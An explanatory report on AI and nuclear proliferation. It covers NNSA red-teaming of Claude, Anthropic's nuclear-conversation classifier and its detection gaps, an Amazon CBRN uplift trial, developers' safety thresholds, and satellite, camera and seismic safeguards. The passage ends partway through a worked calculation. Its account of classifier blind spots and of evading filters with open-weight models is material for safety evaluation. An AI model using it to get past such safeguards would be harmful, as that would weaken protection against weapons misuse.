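Tri-Valley CAREs, a community group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, worries that oversight won't keep up as AI speeds up the lab's work. Environmental reviews and public meetings are already slow, and with AI, more decisions may depend on classified data and company software that outsiders can't examine. The group also fears that a confident but wrong AI summary could leave workers without the right protection. It doesn't cite an accident, but the concern is plausible because one of the original Genesis challenges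 would have AI automate safety analyses at hazardous nuclear facilities and cut planning and documentation time by more than half.

The department promises audit logs, testing and expert supervision. Tri-Valley CAREs wants the department to spell out those promises, with rules on when staff may not use AI, independent checks, and someone accountable when the AI is wrong. These requests seem reasonable for a building that handles plutonium.

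Tri-Valley CAREs also argues, less convincingly, that most of Livermore's AI work must be for nuclear weapons because about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. The budget share doesn't establish this, and the ten Genesis projects that Livermore will lead include work on biology, Earth science and quantum technology. The group replies that even basic science strengthens the staff and computers that weapons work relies on. This is true, but by that standard almost anything the laboratory does would count as weapons work.

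Partnerships with AI companies also create a risk of theft, which could spread weapons knowledge to other countries. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets might also obtain information about nuclear work, because the unclassified systems around the laboratories are less well protected. Digitising the test archive could make a theft more damaging, since a searchable copy might be small enough to carry in a bag, unlike eighty years of paper. The thief would still face the problem that Pakistan and Libya had with their blueprints, though an AI model could help to explain the documents.

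### Other nuclear powers

All the projects described so far are American, so they can't be used to estimate how far China, Russia, Britain or France have gone in using AI in their own weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's remark about its adversaries' intentions doesn't help, because the department gives no example of AI in a foreign weapons programme.

An American-style programme to mine old test data would offer Russia much more than China, which has carried out far fewer tests. China might therefore gain more from AI in missile engineering and production, which depend less on past nuclear tests. Britain could in principle receive American design software directly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons to anyone, but it forbids help with making them only when the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

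Lack of access to a capable language model is unlikely to hold back any nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos needed an agreement with OpenAI and delivery under armed guard to get o3 in 2025. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are much more capable than o3, and a weapons laboratory in any country can download one and run it on a closed network. The laboratory would still have to supply its own test records, validated simulations and experienced designers.

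## Tests of AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge

The weapons laboratories can judge whether a language model helps them by comparing it with their own designers and test records. Outside the laboratories, the evidence comes from tests by developers and governments of how much uplift a model gives. Testers have paid much less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies that used human participants to test AI on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and the tenth covered a mixture.

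### Why secrecy makes the tests harder

Testers have three main methods. They can give the model a set of questions whose answers a computer can mark. They can ask experts to try at length to get dangerous help from it, which is called red-teaming. Or they can run an uplift trial, in which people attempt the same task with and without the model.

Each method needs someone who knows the right answers. In biology, that person can be a university scientist, since much of the relevant research is published in journals, but many of the answers about weapon design are secret. A grader without a security clearance often can't tell whether a plausible design would work, and one with a clearance can't explain the judgment in public. Dobson and Selden similarly could not be sure whether their design would work until their last briefing at Livermore.

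American law complicates these tests, because a nuclear weapon design can be secret even if its author never saw a classified document. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. An AI company that tested its model by asking for a complete design might therefore create a document that its staff cannot legally share.

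According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons also risk violating security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. One trial that Gupta and colleagues list put 153 novices in a real laboratory and found no significant uplift on its main measure. It is hard to think of a nuclear equivalent, because governments control much of the equipment for enriching uranium as well as the uranium itself, and nobody can run a harmless rehearsal of a chain reaction in a weapon.

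OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI did run a smaller exercise on o1, an early reasoning model. It recruited nine nuclear and radiological experts with government or industry experience to question a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

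### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got around the clearance problem by having people with security clearance test them. NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

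Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work. It said it would share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

The lack of published results is hard to interpret. If Claude had given dangerous answers, the NNSA would have wanted to keep that secret. But it might also have kept a reassuring result secret, because publishing the details would reveal which questions its experts consider important. The models tested are also long out of date, so even the full 2024 results would be weak evidence of what Claude can do in late 2026.

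One indirect clue is a list of warning signs that the NNSA gave Anthropic after a year of red-teaming, for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency evidently thought some conversations were worth watching for, but that doesn't mean Claude's answers in them would have helped anyone.

Other industry work is similarly private. The Frontier Model Forum, the main AI companies' industry body, releases material from its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* only after domain experts have reviewed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared the list only with selected organisations.

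### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic used the NNSA's list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. It announced the classifier in August 2025.

The NNSA couldn't share classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

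In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. All the errors were of one kind. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and missed the other 5.2%, but raised no false alarms about benign ones. (An early version of Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* had this the wrong way round, and Axios corrected it.)

If the classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The share is much smaller in real traffic, where almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or someone following the news. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more in practice than it did in the test.

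Zero false alarms in the test also doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to matter in practice. Even if Anthropic used 900 prompts, only about 240 would have been benign, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of them. If one in every thousand nuclear conversations were concerning, that classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones in a set of 100,000 and wrongly flag 999 of the others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

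The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to correctly classify them as harmless. A second stage is a sensible way to handle a rare threat, so needing one isn't a serious criticism of the classifier.

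The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is thin. In Anthropic's main example, the classifier flagged test prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those prompts were deliberately concerning, so they were fairly easy to catch. Anthropic has not reported catching anyone who was trying to build a weapon, and it has no way to count the conversations the classifier missed. The same NNSA material shaped both the classifier and its test, so the 94.8% score mainly measures how well the classifier learned the NNSA's list. The test would not detect a failure to flag dangers missing from that list.

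### Does the classifier guard against anything?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as "both a magic trick and security theater", according to the institute's summary of a WIRED article by Matthew Gault (Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*). She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

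Anthropic had given its reasons two months earlier, when it announced the classifier. It argued that the physics behind nuclear reactors can also be used to build weapons, and that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. This precautionary argument doesn't depend on Claude already being able to help someone build a bomb.

Khlaaf is right about the burden of proof. Anthropic has published no evidence that Claude ever gave useful help towards a nuclear weapon, and a classifier's 96% accuracy is not such evidence. A company also benefits when people believe its product is powerful enough to need the government's nuclear experts. Outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is necessary while the NNSA's findings stay secret.

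Her argument about training data is less convincing. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had no access to nuclear secrets either, yet they produced a credible design. AI models have since proved conjectures whose proofs were not in their training data. A model that can do that might well work out some classified information.

But the same experiment supports Khlaaf's conclusion in another way, because a model that designs a crude weapon today removes a barrier that was already low in 1967. The classifier would be most useful for detecting requests for help with the later, harder stages of a programme, but it is unclear how much of the NNSA's list covers those stages.

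### Amazon's uplift trial

The trial by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, provides much more open evidence. They recruited 527 participants to write attack plans in the four CBRN domains, using either a conventional search engine or an unreleased AI model. Around 135 worked on the nuclear scenario, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science.

The researchers divided the nuclear participants into three groups. One group of 46 used the model from the start, while 44 had only the search engine. The remaining 45 wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and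 in revised plans.

The model gave no material uplift in the nuclear domain by this standard. It crossed the threshold only in the radiological domain, which concerns spreading radiation without a nuclear explosion. In response, Amazon added training data and updated its content filter, and the model passed a retest.

Technical experts estimated that the AI-assisted nuclear plans had an average 8% chance of success, and security experts estimated 14%, both below the study's threshold of 17%. The threshold came from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of sensitive nuclear material, in 19 of which the authorities recovered the material. Thefts that nobody noticed can't appear in such a record, so the true success rate is probably higher, and a higher threshold would have made the result look even more reassuring.

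However, the experts rated 26% of the model's nuclear instruction as equal to an expert's or better, well above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. Gupta and colleagues recommend finding out why the model helped users reach expert-level plans in a calibration test. Good instruction evidently didn't make plans much better, perhaps because users faced obstacles that good instruction doesn't remove.

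The group that revised its plans had an extra four-hour session with the model, and no group had the same extra time without it. Some improvement on the second day could therefore have come from the time alone. This flaw would have made uplift easier to find, so it probably makes the main result more credible. However, the trial could have missed a moderate effect because its rule for material uplift was strict.

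The bigger problem is that the nuclear participants only had to plan the theft and smuggling of fissile material. That makes sense for a study of terrorists and criminals, who can't build an enrichment plant, and it meant the researchers didn't need graders with classified knowledge. But the trial didn't test whether AI helps anyone make fissile material or turn it into a weapon, which is most of what a state has to do.

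### Thresholds in 2026

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks once listed nuclear weapons alongside chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but both now give nuclear weapons less prominence.

Anthropic's earlier threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The policy gives no reason for the change. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with California law does cover nuclear threats.

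Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes detailed chemical and biological evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The card's contents list has no nuclear section. Outsiders can dispute the biological tests, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* does, but they have no nuclear test results to review.

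OpenAI made its change earlier. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework included nuclear threats among the risks it tracked and graded. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved them to a research category for risks that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its newer governance framework includes nuclear risk, but the two upper tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI cites the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, and the secrecy of the necessary knowledge.

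Google has kept a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Amazon's threshold also covers nuclear weapons. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a model crosses it if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a CBRN weapon.

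| Developer | Whose abilities the threshold concerns | Baseline for comparison | Place of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; expert-backed teams | None stated | Absent from the weapons thresholds; in a separate legal framework |
| OpenAI | Novices in the second tier, mainly experts in the third | Tools available in 2021 | In scope, but without a tier of their own |
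| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Same threshold as the other three kinds |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Public tools and research | Same threshold as the other three kinds |

The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a test finds. Google and OpenAI compare a new model with a world before today's chatbots, so the uplift they measure should grow as models improve. Amazon compares its model with public tools, which in the trial meant a search engine. If those tools came to include the latest open-weight models, a new model could give excellent help and still show almost no uplift. That result would accurately measure the new model's contribution but understate the total effect of AI.

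Giving nuclear weapons less attention in tests of AI models is defensible if the aim is to stop individuals from building them. No lone attacker has ever come close to doing so, and in the case histories, materials were the largest expense even for governments. It is less defensible if the concern is proliferation, because governments can pay for the materials.

### What the tests say about states

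Governments with trained staff carry out horizontal proliferation, but the published tests are mostly about people with neither training nor government support. Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled participants, arguing that experts can already plan such attacks and would therefore inflate the measured uplift. This seems mistaken for a trial with a control group, since experts would be in both groups. Their better reason is that most company frameworks are meant to assess whether a model creates new threats from people who posed none before, which testing experts can't show.

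Tests on novices could overstate or understate how much a model would help experts. Experts have less to learn from a model, which should make it less useful to them, but they can also spot its mistakes, ask better questions and carry out its advice in a working laboratory. A lack of tacit knowledge caused much of the delay in past programmes, and a beginner writing a plan over one or two days never gets far enough to need that knowledge.

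A more relevant trial would give experienced engineers a difficult but harmless technical problem and measure how much sooner those with an AI model found the cause of a failure than those without one. The trial would take months and require real equipment. If the problem more closely resembled weapons work, a government would have to run the trial in secret.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons, according to its record of changes to its policy. Anthropic removed this threshold when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The closest replacement covers expert-backed teams, but only for new chemical and biological weapons.

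Another threshold in the 2026 policy is more relevant to vertical proliferation. It covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, where it is easier to measure. Anthropic also argues that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

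### Models outside the developers' control

The classifier can only screen conversations that pass through Anthropic's systems. A government that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers has no such filter, and the developer never sees its questions. The downloaded model keeps its safety training, but Google warns that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove the safeguards.

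Someone who avoids the filters by using an open-weight model gets a slightly less capable model, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The lag may differ between skills, so it could be longer or shorter for nuclear knowledge.

A government that would not use a hosted model would probably have to wait only months for an equally good open-weight model. That lag is short compared with a weapons programme, since even the faster, early programmes in Hymans's count took about seven years on average. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but the hardware would cost very little compared with an enrichment plant.

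Filters on hosted models are most likely to catch amateurs and the early mistakes of badly run programmes, because competent governments will probably assume that their questions are monitored. A scientist who asked Claude about nuclear weapons might alert an American company that works with the NNSA, much as buying from Khan's network exposed Libya.

The NNSA can download an open-weight model without a company's permission and red-team it in the same kind of classified setting it used for Claude. If it found something dangerous, though, no developer could add a filter to the copies already in other countries.

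## Trials of AI for finding hidden nuclear activity

Filters on AI models can't stop every government, so inspectors and intelligence agencies still have to catch secret weapons programmes. AI might help them expose these programmes earlier, which could make horizontal proliferation harder even while other AI tools made the technical work easier.

### What inspectors look for

Most monitoring focuses on fissile material. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, while weaponisation is much harder to observe. IAEA inspectors visit declared plants, check the operators' records, put seals on equipment and install cameras that run between visits. Intelligence agencies add satellite reconnaissance and intercepted communications, and sometimes share what they find.

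Before the 1990s the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. It largely missed Iraq's weapons programme, which came to light in 1991, because Iraq had not declared some of the sites. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s exposed similar gaps. According to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, an advisory group told the IAEA in 1993 and 1994 to look into buying satellite photographs. The agency could adopt some new measures at once, and in 1997 it set out those that needed more legal authority in the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol gives the agency information about more of its fuel cycle and lets inspectors into more places.

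The Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, and 137 of them had the protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

IAEA analysts also read scientific papers, news reports, trade databases and social media for anything that doesn't fit a state's declaration. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, lists sorting through these sources and reviewing camera footage as the tasks where AI already helps. It adds that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend a safeguards conclusion.

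### Satellite images

The IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). Analysts compare images of a site from different dates, look for new construction and check the layout against the state's declaration. A computer could do much of this comparison.

The published trials are small, and most come from laboratories. In *A Review on the State of the Art of Machine Learning*, Elliott, Shields and Trevino (2022) of Idaho National Laboratory listed 330 known reactor sites, gathered images for most of them and tried an image classifier, which averaged 86% accuracy in a preliminary test before any tuning. That figure doesn't separate missed sites from false alarms, which is what an inspector would most need to know. Known reactors are also easier to identify than a secret enrichment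 plant, and the team had not yet extended the method to enrichment. Image models have improved a good deal since 2022, so the result is a poor guide to what a current one could do.

In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick out structures at well-known nuclear complexes. It found most of them, with some false positives. Such a model would save analysts time, but working out what happens inside a building is much harder than outlining it.

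*Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (Larson and Laffite, 2022), a paper by two IAEA staff members, describes a system for detecting changes to buildings and notes that models developed for cities have more trouble with the varied buildings at nuclear sites. The 2025 workshop was still recommending that the agency develop internal benchmarks for satellite analysis, so there was probably no agreed way to measure how well any of these models worked under safeguards conditions.

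Parada and colleagues also warn that a state could use AI to fake satellite images that falsely implicate another country. AI may help detect the forgeries, but analysts will have to spend time authenticating images they could once have mostly trusted.

### Camera footage

The best evidence is for using AI on surveillance camera footage. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and very little of what they record matters to inspectors.

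Euratom, which runs the European Union's own nuclear inspections, is introducing an AI tool to help review camera surveillance. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events needing close human review from 700 in six months to 11. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate small model for each camera and area of interest, on top of a general vision model, because sites differ so much. Inspectors supply the labels and keep control of the review. Several of the paper's authors work at the IAEA, and the developers validated the tool at the inspectorates.

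The 98% figure measures saved labour and would be just as high if one of the 689 discarded events had been a theft. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still catches every relevant event, but it doesn't say how many the test included or give a miss rate. Real diversions are so rare that no trial could include many.

Sandia National Laboratories tried to get around that shortage by training a detector only on normal activity, so it flags whatever looks unusual. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) says Sandia has handed the algorithm to the IAEA, but gives no error rate.

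Other results come from the laboratory. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports that a model trained on about 1,900 images reached a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 test images. This score reflects both missed objects and false alarms. It measures how well the model recognises objects, not whether it can tell that an object is somewhere it shouldn't be. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used newer models that let an inspector search images by typing a description. They demonstrated the tool in a training exercise, where it processed the images overnight.

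However, cameras watch declared sites, so AI is most advanced in the part of safeguards that already existed when Iraq's programme went unnoticed. It may still help indirectly if inspectors use the time saved to look for undeclared activity.

### Seismic monitoring of the test ban

The test-ban organisation's stations pick up earthquakes, mining blasts and, very occasionally, nuclear tests. Software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. NET-VISA, a newer program, does this with Bayesian statistics. It models how often events occur in each region, how their signals travel and how reliably each station detects them, then searches for the set of events that best explains the recordings.

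In its developers' tests, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use, but its effect in real operations was smaller. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisation has run NET-VISA since January 2018 as an additional scanner alongside the older software. The paper compares bulletins from three periods and finds that NET-VISA added about 4.6% to the events on one of the organisation's lists. The gain was presumably smaller because human analysts had already been adding many of the events that the old software missed.

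This is the only one of the four uses with a published measurement from routine work at an international verification body. Nearly all of the 4.6% more events will be small natural ones, so the chance of detecting a nuclear test doesn't rise by the same percentage. Allison and Herzog note that the organisation aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90% of the time. NET-VISA probably matters most for weaker signals, which are the hardest to identify, like the two tremors on the day of China's alleged test in 2020. An on-site inspection might help there, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

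Adoption has been slow. The project began in 2009, and *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, June 2023) still described continued development. Allison and Herzog expect such delays because validation rules, commercial secrecy, bureaucracy and governments protective of their sovereignty hinder the adoption of new detection methods.

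### Trade records

A country that imports equipment for a weapons programme leaves records of orders, payments and shipments. Allison and Herzog say that intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to search such records for illicit purchases, but give no error rates, which the agencies have little reason to publish.

False alarms are likely to be a serious problem because many of the relevant goods have ordinary industrial uses. Following shipments worked against the Khan network, but that success came from years of intelligence on a known group of suppliers. Screening all of world trade for an unknown buyer is much harder.

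### The base-rate problem

Suppose a country has five hidden nuclear sites among 100,000 possible buildings, and a detector flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the other buildings. On average, it will find 4.5 of the five sites and wrongly flag about 1,000 other buildings. Although the detector sounds accurate, fewer than one in 200 of its flags will be correct.

Adding a second source of the same quality, such as a different kind of sensor or trade records, reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. The table assumes that analysts pursue only the sites that every source flags.

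| Sources that must agree | Hidden sites found, out of 5 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | About 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Two | 4.05 | About 10 | 29% |
| Three | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97% |

The price is more missed sites. With three sources, analysts would overlook more than a quarter of them.

It is hard to make two detectors' errors independent. Two AI models given the same photograph will often make the same mistake, such as flagging a chemical works that resembles an enrichment plant. If the second detector repeated a fifth of the first's false alarms, about 208 would remain, instead of the ten expected if their errors were independent.

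Searches for more ordinary things have run into the same problem. *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development* (2020) tested a model for finding solar panels in aerial images on tiles where panels were as rare as they are in reality. In one test, the model found 142 tiles with panels, missed 67 and raised 2,277 false alarms, so about 6% of its flags were right. In another, it raised only 177 false alarms but missed 53 of the 90 tiles with panels. About 2% of the tiles in both tests had panels, making them several hundred times as common as the hidden sites in the example.

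*Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning* (2020) reports more encouraging results. A model searched 237,000 square kilometres of Brazil and found every visible mine, but it also produced a considerable number of false positives, which the researchers corrected by hand. A person can easily recognise a mine in a satellite image, but can't determine whether a suspected site is an enrichment plant just by zooming in.

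The IAEA could not easily check 1,000 false alarms, since acquiring one new image of each would take more than half as many images as it acquired in all of 2023. AI is thus more useful for following up a suspicion than for searching a whole country. If a tip from an intelligence agency, or information that a state supplied under its Additional Protocol, narrowed the search to 1,000 buildings, the first detector would raise only about ten false alarms.

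### Inspections in Iran

Ten suspicious sites are few enough to visit, if the government allows it. Iran has mostly not allowed it since June 2025.

The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel began attacking nuclear facilities there on 13 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo to resume inspections, but the UN then reimposed sanctions and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the IAEA board in November that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities.

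Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) records further strikes on nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but hardly any took place. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, with China, Russia and Niger against (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). In November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) listed only one place that inspectors had visited in the previous quarter, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

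Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. It no longer knows what has happened to this material. In its report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it can't conclude "that there has been no diversion".

Better image analysis would do little about this. The locations of the bombed plants are already known, and the four Western powers on the board, citing Grossi, say there is "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out. AI might help intelligence agencies look for the missing uranium, but a satellite can't weigh it or measure its enrichment. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time, and it is still bound by its ordinary safeguards agreement from 1974, but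 neither agreement has got inspectors back into the damaged plants.

Satellite pictures are still more useful when inspectors are shut out, because there is less other evidence, but a government can refuse to explain what they show. The attacks may also have made it harder for inspectors to get access elsewhere, if other governments conclude that an enemy can bomb any site that inspectors know about.

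### Checking limits on existing arsenals

The same tools could help restrain vertical proliferation. Seismic monitoring already does, because it detects the nuclear powers' test explosions as well as those of other countries.

Software that reviews surveillance camera footage could be adapted to help verify a ban on making fissile material for weapons. Inspectors would watch enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear-weapon states much as they watch those in other countries. The software would need retraining for each new camera. The obstacle is political, because the nuclear-weapon states are exempt from compulsory safeguards and would have to agree to the inspections.

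The base rate would be much more favorable for missiles. If a treaty required a country to list 500 silos, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about five false alarms, few enough for people to check. In a search for unlisted silos, the base rate would again be unfavorable, though a silo field is a large construction project and hard to overlook.

Counting silos doesn't reveal how many warheads a country has, because a missile may carry one or several and many warheads are in storage. A limit on warheads would again depend on letting inspectors in, which no treaty has required of the United States and Russia since New START expired.

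*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts, conducted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The experts saw faster arms control as an opportunity, but also pointed to falling confidence that anyone can find a secret weapons programme. These are opinions, not measurements, but they are consistent, because arms control mostly involves checking things that a state has declared. Governments may object to AI tools for arms control, since software that counts a country's mobile missiles could also help an enemy target them.

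## A formal model of concealment against detection

Better detection makes proliferation harder only while it stays ahead of concealment methods. Allison and Herzog modeled that race mathematically for horizontal proliferation, specifically for states that try to build a bomb in secret.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The model's account of government behaviour is based on the work of the political scientist Vipin Narang. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) asked how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most scholars had asked why, and identified four strategies. A hedger builds up nuclear latency but stops short of a weapon. A hider builds in secret and hopes nobody finds out until the weapon is ready. A sprinter builds openly and as fast as it can. In sheltered pursuit, a state builds under the protection of a major power that could stop it but has other priorities,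 as Pakistan did under US protection after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out how Narang predicts each state's choice. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, if a great power formally guarantees its security, or if its politicians can't agree that they want a bomb. Otherwise it pursues one. It sprints if it is too strong for anyone to stop, accepts shelter if a major power needs the state, and hides otherwise. Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, objects that a signed guarantee matters less than whether the state believes its protector would honour it.

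Most states that tried to hide their nuclear weapons programs failed. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, six sprinted, three had shelter, and only South Africa hid successfully, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Switzer counts ten states that tried to hide, so nine failed. Some came close, and Narang thinks Syria was within weeks of finishing its secret reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007.

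A model of hiding therefore describes the route taken by one in ten nuclear powers. Better detection would not have stopped Pakistan, because the United States could have intervened but chose not to. Narang expects many future proliferators to hide, however, since most of the remaining candidates are weak enough for others to stop. The model may therefore fit future cases better than past ones.

### How the model works

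Allison and Herzog use two indices. P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection in year t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 in 2025 and D at 50. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is P − D, so it starts at −30. The indices have no units, and only the gap between them affects the results.

P follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards a ceiling, here 120:

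P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23 in the slow scenario, 0.33 in the medium one and 1.19 in the fast one. While P is far below the ceiling, it doubles every three years, 25 months and seven months, respectively. Allison and Herzog chose a smooth curve because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons.

D rises in steps because governments have tended to upgrade detection only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, ending at 59.

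The gap between the indices determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κ × RAI))

The constant κ, normally 0.4, sets how sharply the chance of detection falls as the proliferator's ability to conceal outpaces others' ability to detect. The 0.1 is a floor, so even the best-concealed programme has a 10% chance of being found.

The last parameter is λ, the rate of secret attempts, which Allison and Herzog set at 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They estimated that about ten advanced states know the whole fuel cycle but have no bomb, and gave each a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. As a check, they counted the secret efforts that both began and came to light between 1991 and 2024. There were two, Iran's and Syria's, or 0.06 a year, though this count leaves out any programmes that were never found.

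The risk over T years is an integral:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

R is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt goes undetected, summed over the whole period. R(10) is therefore the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

### The slow case by hand

With slow growth, P overtakes D when it reaches 55, the level of D between years 3 and 7:

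120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

e^(−0.23t) = (120/55 − 1) / 5 = 0.236

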